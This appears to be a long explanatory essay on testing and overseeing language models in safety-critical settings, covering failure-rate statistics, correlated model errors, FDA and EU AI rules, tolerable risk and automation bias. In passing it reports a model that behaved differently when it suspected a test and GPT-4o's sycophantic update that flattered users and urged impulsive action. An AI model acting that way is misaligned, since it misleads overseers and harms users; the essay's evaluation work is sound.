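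But somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right, as Butler and Finelli noted. If a doctor needs five minutes per message, checking 300,000 messages takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. For most deployments, testing is therefore limited by the number of cases with trustworthy answers. Few deployments need to be as reliable as an aircraft, but demonstrating even a failure rate of one in 100,000 this way takes a lot of work.

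### Getting further than the test record

Releasing a system in stages limits the harm from failures that the test did not reveal. Suppose the system with 250 clean cases actually fails 1.2% of the time. An operator who goes straight to 100,000 cases will have about 1,200 failures, while one who starts with 1,000 cases and follows up every patient will have about 12 and can then stop using the system.

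In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose that a developer show that the expected level of safety is acceptable, admit that the estimate is uncertain, and use feedback after release to reduce the uncertainty quickly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation so far supports a prediction for a limited period ahead, and the predictions get stronger as the record grows. Both approaches depend on failures being discovered soon, so they suit a model that handles refunds better than one that screens for cancer, where a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years.

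Evidence from before the test can also count. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworks Kalra and Paddock's calculation to include evidence about how developers built and verified the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, one of the researchers behind the paper calls this more realistic than starting from ignorance, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions. The researcher also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. Littlewood and Strigini explained in their 1993 paper that anyone who tests a program for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million must more or less have believed this beforehand.

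Such prior confidence is especially hard to justify for machine-learned systems. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing them with separate safety systems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The clinics' filter, which sends any mention of chest pain to a nurse, is a simple example. Engineers can inspect every rule in it and be nearly certain that it catches the phrase "chest pain". But it will miss a message that says "tight feeling across my front", and the clinics then have to rely on the model.

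Testers can also learn more from each query by running it many times to estimate how likely it is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording a single success or failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such probabilities from a small test set to forecast the risk in deployments up to 1,000 times larger. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 7,725 rewordings of 309 queries and estimated the risk of each one in a 30% sample. These estimates reliably predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. Both forecasts account for a larger number of queries, but the 2025 study did not examine what happens when people start asking different kinds of questions.

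### When a record stops applying

That limitation also affects the rule of three, which assumes that cases in use resemble those in the test. People use language models differently as they become familiar with them. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The clinics' patients might discover that the sorter books appointments quickly and start describing minor problems in more alarming terms. The clinics would then need to test a new sample of messages.

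A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed a 2026 incident in which a model had attacked a real software project, newer models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the operator learns nothing about its behaviour in use from a longer clean record in testing. Checking a random sample of real cases avoids this problem, provided the model cannot tell which cases people will check.

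Model updates are a more routine cause of lost evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would become the default for all free users within the week, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. In the company's internal tests, the new model made 62% fewer factual errors than an earlier model, but it may still have made more errors on some kinds of question. An organisation that had tested the old model for a particular job would have to test the new one too.

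Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase a program's failure rate, and that only a long period without failures can show that a fix was good. A developer's past successes give only modest reassurance. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five good updates, the sixth still has a one-in-seven chance of being bad.

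Some of the old evidence can still be used after an update. The 2020 reworking of Kalra and Paddock's calculation includes a way to apply part of a record to a new version or a new environment, but the result depends on what the assessor can justify about how the old and new failure rates are related. For routine updates, the clinics have an easier option: they can keep their old messages with the correct answers and run each new release on them before switching. This will catch old kinds of mistakes that have returned, but it may miss new ones.

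### Errors that occur together

The rule of three also assumes that cases fail independently, which is a poor assumption when one model handles all of them. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have one patient who takes the same dangerous combination of drugs, and each doctor has a 1% chance of not knowing about the danger. If the doctors' knowledge gaps are independent, about ten patients will get the wrong advice. The chance that more than 30 will is less than one in ten million.

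Now suppose one model advises all 1,000 patients and also has a 1% chance of not knowing. The expected number of patients who get the wrong advice is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that nobody does and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Real doctors aren't fully independent, because they read the same guidelines and may have attended the same schools, but they are much less alike than copies of the same model.

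Shared errors also weaken test records. Suppose 250 test messages cover 25 kinds of problem, ten for each kind, and a model always gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. The 250 clean results then count as only 25 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 12% instead of 1.2%. However, once somebody finds the gap in the model's knowledge, a single correction can protect every patient, whereas finding and retraining ten scattered doctors is much harder.

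Using several different models helps less than it would if they made mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so using the two best models may provide little protection.

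When one model in the study graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A second model used as an automatic check can approve errors in the same way. In the study's hiring simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. That comparison exaggerates the effect of shared errors, because some applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and good judges would also have agreed to reject them.

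Some of the agreement between models on multiple-choice tests comes from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. All the models gave the same answer on one of these questions, and all but one model gave the same answer on six more. In some cases the models agreed because the question or its answer key was flawed.

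Later evidence still points to strong correlation between models' errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote might have scored lower even without correlated errors, because it gave weaker and stronger models equal weight. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of them.

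Programs written by people have the same weakness. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, a majority vote among them would fail on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

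### One update that reached everyone

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

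The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. It later concluded that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

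A larger trial of the same kind might not have helped. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so more users could have made the company more confident in a bad update. The rule of three has the same weakness, because "*n* cases without a failure" covers only the kinds of failure that testers were looking for.

OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release, from early usage and internal signals. Wider use provides more evidence of failures but also increases the harm they cause. If a system causes serious harm in one case in 10,000, an operator with 100 cases a day will see the first one after about 100 days, on average. An operator with a million cases a day will have about 100 on the first day. The larger operator can learn the failure rate almost immediately if it follows up its cases, but by then it will have harmed about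 100 people.

Small operators have too little data to measure rare failures. By 2015, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, none fatal. Kalra and Paddock report that this was too little driving to show whether the cars injured or killed people less often than human drivers did. The fleet, now called Waymo, had to drive many more miles on public roads before anyone could make that comparison.

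## Grading the stakes and setting a tolerable failure rate

A clean record over 3,000 cases is good evidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000. A failure rate near that limit would be easily acceptable for appointment reminders but alarming for insulin doses. To decide how much evidence a deployment needs, an evaluator has to grade the harm one wrong output can do and then choose a tolerable failure rate.

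### What makes one error costly

The importance of a field is a poor guide to how much harm an error in it would do. For example, drafting a clinic letter and changing a dose are both "healthcare". The table compares two errors that a language model might make in the same clinic.

| Part of the stakes | Wrong date in an appointment letter | Insulin dose ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually a wasted journey | Coma or death |
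| Reversibility | The clinic can rebook | Sugar works if somebody acts in time, but brain damage is permanent |
| Time to detection | The day of the visit | Hours, or not until morning if the patient is asleep |
| Who bears the harm | The patient, and the clinic through an empty slot | The patient |
| Chance to refuse or appeal | The patient can phone and check | Little, if the patient does not know that a model chose the dose |

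Whether an error can be reversed often depends on how soon someone notices it. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can restore a wrongly deleted record on day 29 but not on day 31. Slow detection also lets errors accumulate. The clinics' message sorter handles about 540 messages a day, so a fault that takes a month to notice can affect about 16,000 of them.

Who bears the harm also affects how much we can infer from a lack of checking. A company has a reason to look for its agent's mistakes if it bears the losses, but it may stop checking simply because its customers bear them instead. Doctors and developers already disagree about who should answer for errors. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible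 for the safety of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but not a model's rejection of their benefits claim. Even if they win the payments back on appeal, they may have lost their flat while waiting.

Averaging these parts into one score would be a mistake, because an easy appeals process does not make up for a fatal dose. For each kind of error, a judge needs to estimate both how bad the harm would be and how often an uncaught error would lead to it. Grading only by the worst imaginable outcome doesn't work, because almost any error could kill somebody. A wrong date in a letter, for example, could make a patient miss a cancer scan.

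### Whether answering health questions is safety-critical

In 2025, people disagreed about whether language models were already doing safety-critical work. One side counted their use in healthcare as safety-critical, though it considered this use basically fine and probably beneficial. The other side did not count tools that speed up documentation or chatbots that only advise.

The first position usefully keeps stakes apart from reliability, since failure could still be serious in a use that has gone well for years. The second makes the label depend on supervision. This is reasonable for a doctor who can recognise a bad answer, but much less convincing for someone alone at night who asks whether their chest pain can wait until morning. That person makes the decision, but may have only the chatbot's answer to go on. Documentation can be dangerous too, if the next doctor prescribes from a note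 that leaves out an allergy.

### The FDA's two axes

In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the US FDA suggested grading such uses on two axes. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA did not address whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

The activity axis describes what the software does. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out its four positions with examples. Software may give information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble. It may give information that directs action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care. It may act under a clinician's supervision, or it may act on its own. The consequences axis rates the harm from relying on a wrong output, from limited to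 severe.

The table places three of the FDA's examples, with a possible harm added for each.

| Function | Activity | Consequences of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a patient whether to go to hospital with chest pain | Information that directs action | High: the patient stays at home with a heart attack |
| Prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Autonomous action | Lower: usually a side effect or a drug that doesn't work |
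| Start clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Autonomous action | Severe: bleeding in the brain |

The FDA places the chest-pain advice high on the consequences axis, even though it is only information, and places advice to put hydrocortisone cream on poison ivy low, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes devices through FDA review. These placements support the view that answering some health questions can be safety-critical.

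The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Hall Render, explains that an answer becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also drift from general information to instructions, so a tester who scores only the first answer may miss the riskiest part.

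*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes, consequences and activity, to ISO 14971, an international medical device standard under which manufacturers estimate both the severity of a harm and its probability. People check software less as it becomes more autonomous, so a wrong output is more likely to do damage. Of the test's four parts, the consequences axis measures stakes and the activity axis mostly measures oversight.

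The FDA doesn't fully separate the two. It is considering placing tools that patients use higher on the consequences axis, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes treating patient tools as riskier by default. The Chamber, a business federation, also wants a tool's place on the axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews its output before anyone acts on it.

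Grading the stakes lower because a reviewer checks the output may suit a regulator who needs one overall level of risk. In the four-part test, it would count the reviewer twice, because oversight is a separate condition. If a clinic dismissed its reviewer, the stakes would appear to rise, even though a wrong dose would injure a patient as badly as before. Anyone applying the test should grade the harm as if nobody catches the error.

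### What the FDA has left open

The FDA has said that it may expect more evidence as risk increases, but not how much evidence each region of the grid would need. Covington, another law firm, also notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the grid has no clear relation to the existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). A developer can't tell from the grid whether a particular function is a medical device.

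The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that companies and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It also warns that if a small difference in placement brings much heavier regulation, manufacturers will design around the boundary instead of the risk. Lenz thinks a more basic gap is that the FDA does not discuss how developers should derive acceptance criteria for systems whose outputs vary. Without such criteria, a developer can measure a failure rate but can't say whether it is low enough.

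The FDA also asks whether it could accept weaker evidence before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells monitoring work, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a pre-release study tests one version on one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz points out that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them.

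Whether it is sensible to release a system and rely on monitoring to catch its failures depends on how serious those failures are and whether they can be reversed. Suppose a newly released system fails 12 of its first 1,000 patients. If the failures are rashes from an antibiotic, patients will report them within days and a doctor can change the drug. If they are brain haemorrhages, monitoring would count them just as accurately but couldn't undo the harm.

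The FDA had received more than 500 comments by early November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the agency's digital health director has said it aims to issue formal guidance. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview, so the guidance may not apply to most of the health questions people ask language models.

### High-risk and high-impact uses in law

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk. The high-risk list covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services, and names particular tasks in each, such as filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has finished. The exemption doesn't apply to systems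 that profile people. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also classed as high-risk.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

The US federal definition covers a wider range of subjects but applies only to federal agencies' own use of AI. A 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget defines a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

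Suppose a government agency uses a language model on applications for disability benefits. If the model ranks the applicants and officials reject those at the bottom, the use would probably count as high-risk in the EU and high-impact in the US. If the model only puts each file's documents in date order, the use probably wouldn't count under either set of rules. A private health insurer's use of a model to set prices would be on the EU list but outside the US definition. The clinics' sorter is a borderline case in the EU because it reads ordinary messages, some of which describe emergencies.

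Both definitions are more useful than the name of a field because they depend on how the system's output affects people. But they sort uses into two groups without grading them, and neither includes an error rate. The EU requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so someone else has to set the number.

### Turning a grade into a number

The calculation needs three quantities. Let *H* be the number of serious harms that people would accept over some period, *N* the number of cases in which a failure could cause one, and *s* the chance that an uncaught failure does so. The highest tolerable failure rate is then

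*p* = *H* / (*N* × *s*)

Suppose the clinics would accept one serious injury in ten years from urgent messages that the sorter marks "routine". If 1% of messages are urgent, about 20,000 urgent ones will arrive in that time. Suppose also that only one missed message in 20 leads to a serious injury, because most patients call again or recover anyway. The tolerable miss rate is then 1 / (20,000 × 0.05), or one urgent message in 1,000. By the rule of three, the clinics would need 3,000 urgent messages without a miss to support that rate, which is about 18 months of traffic.

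Somebody still has to choose *H*. Patients bear the harm, so they have a strong claim to take part in the choice.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, which limit how often protective equipment, such as a valve that shuts off gas when pressure gets too high, may fail. At level 1, the equipment must fail less than once in every ten times it has to act. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the limit at level 4 is one in 10,000. Engineers choose the level by comparing how often an accident would happen without the equipment to how often they could tolerate one.

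The sorter's failure rate of one in 1,000 looks like the limit for level 3. But that limit applies to equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, and the sorter receives 2,000 urgent messages a year. For equipment in frequent use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and even level 1 allows only about one in 11 years. The sorter would miss two urgent messages a year, more than 20 times that limit. Because a low failure rate per case can still mean too many failures per year, a supplier who cites a safety level should say whether it is based on failures per use or per hour.

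Engineers also tolerate a higher failure rate when there are independent layers of protection. If a nurse phoned every "routine" patient the next day and caught nine in ten missed emergencies in time, the sorter could miss one urgent message in 100 and patients would be just as safe. A second language model would justify a smaller increase, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. A reviewer belongs in this calculation because having one doesn't change the stakes grade.

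Aviation regulators derived their tolerable failure rate from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limits each to one per billion flight hours.

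For a language model that sets insulin doses, the same number would be impractical to verify by testing. If a million patients each got one dose a day, one fatal error per billion doses would mean a death about every three years. Supporting that rate would take 3 billion doses without a fatal error, or more than eight years of use. Aircraft makers combine the known failure rates of independent parts rather than rely on such tests. For software, they follow stricter development procedures as the consequences get worse and trace the code back to written requirements, which nobody can do with a language model's answers.

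Two of aviation's practices do carry over. One is the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A short conventional program could enforce this for insulin by rejecting any dose outside limits that a doctor has set. The other is to divide the total allowance for harm among the ways a system can cause it. If the sorter can injure patients in ten ways, and the clinics accept one injury a decade in total, each way gets a tenth of that allowance, and the tolerable rate for missed urgent messages falls to one in 10,000.

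The standard "no worse than the human it replaces" avoids choosing *H*. The FDA is considering a version that would use a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician" as the benchmark, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Suppose the clinics' nurse misses one urgent message in 50. A sorter with the same miss rate would meet this standard, but it would cause about two serious injuries a year, when the clinics said they would accept one every ten years. The clinics would then have to admit either that the nurse's rate was never acceptable or that their target was unrealistic.

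The human error rate is also hard to measure, because someone has to recheck the nurse's decisions, including those that caused no complaint. If a clinic's nurse is unusually good, the median clinician may be the wrong comparison. Nobody reads weekend messages until Monday, so even a mediocre sorter might be an improvement then. The risks can also differ when the average error rates are equal, because the nurse's misses are probably scattered, while the sorter may miss every patient who describes a heart attack as indigestion.

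None of these methods accounts for a system's benefits. Doing so requires a break-even failure rate, at which the expected harm equals the expected gain.

### Small harms to millions of people

Grading one output at a time can miss harms that are trivial for each person but large in total. One harm the FDA is considering is "over-escalation", or sending people to get care they don't need. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about minor symptoms from 10 million people and wrongly sends 1% of them to an emergency department. Most of those 100,000 people lose only an evening and some money, but the crowding may delay treatment for someone with a stroke.

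Philosophers disagree about whether many small harms can add up to something as bad as one large harm. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers could free the technician only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match, and Scanlon thought they should do so at once, however many millions were watching. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that adds an imperceptible amount of pain for each of a thousand victims. Together, the presses leave the victims in agony.

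Scanlon's viewers each lose a few minutes of football, while Parfit's victims each receive a thousand small harms. The same distinction applies to deployments. If a shopping assistant costs each of 10 million people a dollar once, nobody is much worse off. If a companion chatbot makes the same person slightly more isolated every day for years, the harm to that person may be severe, and it belongs in the stakes grade even though no single message caused it. So do small harms that add up in something people share, such as an emergency department.

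A deployment does not meet the high-stakes condition if the harms it causes are scattered and never combine, however many there are. Those harms still count against its benefits. A developer who adds up five minutes saved for each of 10 million users must also add up the minutes lost.

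## Finding out how much human oversight remains

A stakes grade describes the harm an error would do if nobody caught it. To judge the fourth condition, an evaluator has to find out how often somebody would catch it. At the clinics, this is the chance that a person notices an urgent message marked "routine" while there is still time to help the patient. The evaluator can't get that figure from the procedure manual, which describes only what people are supposed to do.

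### Forms of oversight, from strongest to weakest

People can check a system before, during or after it acts. The table lists five forms of checking in rough order of strength, using the clinics' sorter as the example.

| Form | At the clinics | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each output | A nurse confirms every label before the system books anything | Any error the nurse recognises, before it does harm | Plausible errors and missing information |
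| Live monitoring with power to interrupt | A nurse watches the labels appear and can stop the system | A run of strange results | Actions that finish before the nurse can react |
| Retrospective review of all cases | A nurse reads every message that evening | Errors that do their harm slowly | Fast or irreversible harm |
| Review of a sample | A nurse reads one message in 20 | Faults that keep recurring | Most single errors |
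| Appeal by the person affected | A patient phones to dispute the label | Errors the patient notices and can contest | Errors the patient can't see |

Approval comes first because the reviewer can catch an error before it reaches anyone, and it can work very well. *For the record*, a review of voice software for medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to find because the clinician has to notice that something is missing. A nurse who approves labels will have the same trouble if the screen shows only the system's summary of a message.

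Live monitoring works only if the person has time to react. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports that the car had driven itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator could have taken over at any point, but the alert came too late to help.

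Retrospective review on Monday evening may come soon enough for a patient who wrote that morning about an infected cut, but too late for one having a stroke.

Reviewing a sample of AI-drafted medical notes can reveal recurring faults but does little to protect any particular patient. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 visit notes and assessed 356 of them (4.7%) for errors such as omissions and invented details. If those 356 were a random sample, any one faulty note had a 4.7% chance of being included, but a fault that affected 50 notes had a 91% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. How large a sample is worth reviewing depends on the cost of review and the harm it prevents.

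Appeals rely on the people affected by a decision, who usually know the least about the system. A patient whose message was marked "routine" may assume that a nurse decided they could wait. People also rarely appeal against errors in their favour, so the number of appeals is a poor estimate of the number of errors.

### Measuring oversight that works

The share of harmful errors that people stop is the product of three fractions: the share that reach a reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer recognises, and the share of recognised errors that someone can still correct. Suppose nurses reread a tenth of the "routine" messages, recognise 80% of the missed emergencies among them and reach half of those patients in time. They then prevent harm from only 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%, of the missed emergencies, even though the clinics could accurately describe the arrangement as "daily clinical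 review".

The time spent on each review shows whether careful checking was possible. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. If one nurse approved all 540 of a day's labels in an hour, the nurse would spend an average of less than seven seconds on each. A long review time is weak evidence of careful checking, since the nurse may have left a message open while answering the phone.

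Another measure is the share of outputs that reviewers change. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes 100 clinicians who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft 58% of the time, and in 43% of those cases they kept more than a tenth of its text. Only about a quarter of all replies therefore kept more than a tenth of a draft, so the clinicians were still writing most of their replies themselves.

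When reviewers change few of a system's outputs, it is hard to tell whether they agree with a good system or have stopped reading. Frequent changes don't prove good oversight either. Walter (2023) cites research on judges who received algorithmic advice and often overruled it in ways that harmed defendants. Following the advice would have considerably reduced incarceration with no loss of public safety.

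Planting errors directly tests whether reviewers catch them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and, partway through, saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the request early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

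The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic alternative was safer. But even if real users caught three times the testers' 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

The clinics could run a similar test by slipping invented emergencies into the "routine" pile. They would need to make the messages realistic and keep them rare, since a nurse who expects frequent tests will be unusually alert. They would also need to plant a fair number, because a nurse who catches all of 20 planted emergencies could still be missing up to 14% of real ones.

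### How readily people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the habit of relying too much on automated advice and discounting contrary evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Most of the recent experiments test only errors of commission, though the clinics worry mainly about errors of omission.

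Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on about half the problems, then followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone got 46% of the answers right. Those with access got 71% right on problems where the chatbot was correct and 32% where it was wrong, and they were more confident overall than the people working alone.

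The 80% figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot, because its wrong answers were the tempting ones and most people working alone also got the problems wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. In a later experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Reviewers at work often don't get feedback that quickly.

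Professionals make the same mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Since only half of their recommendations contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the overall gap. However, no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because doctors lost good advice, not because they followed bad advice.

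Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

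Reviewers also do not reliably notice when a system is biased. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one.

Other studies have found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and have no stake in the answer.

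These results are compatible, because automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. An evaluator therefore has to test the deployment's own reviewers rather than rely on a detection rate from a published experiment.

Better design can raise that rate. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify, but they can also make people more trusting. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with AI recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Doctors who also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation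 was scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so it may fail on cases that all the models get wrong.

### When the law counts a decision as automated

The same gap between formal and real oversight arises in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent or contractual necessity.

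If the ban on "solely" automated decisions applied only when no person took part, a company could avoid it by paying somebody to click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a stricter view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that automatically scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Banks, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend, but the court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it (*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*). A low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that the involvement of bank staff therefore made no difference.

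The court's approach suggests first checking, for any deployment, how often the final decision differs from the system's output. If it almost never does, the system is in effect making the decisions. Someone might still catch an error, though, because even a careful loan officer might agree with accurate scores nearly every time. The bank could test this by planting some wrong scores and seeing whether the loan officers catch them.

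The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposed change to Article 22.

*Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness, explains that under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human overseers of high-risk systems should understand and respond to anomalies, mainly to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must also build these systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. These duties don't apply yet, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. When the Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine published a call for mandatory tests of human oversight.

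### What Anthropic found in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how much oversight agents have in real use. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude read each call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Risk scores ranged from 1, if a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, if it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores in each group.

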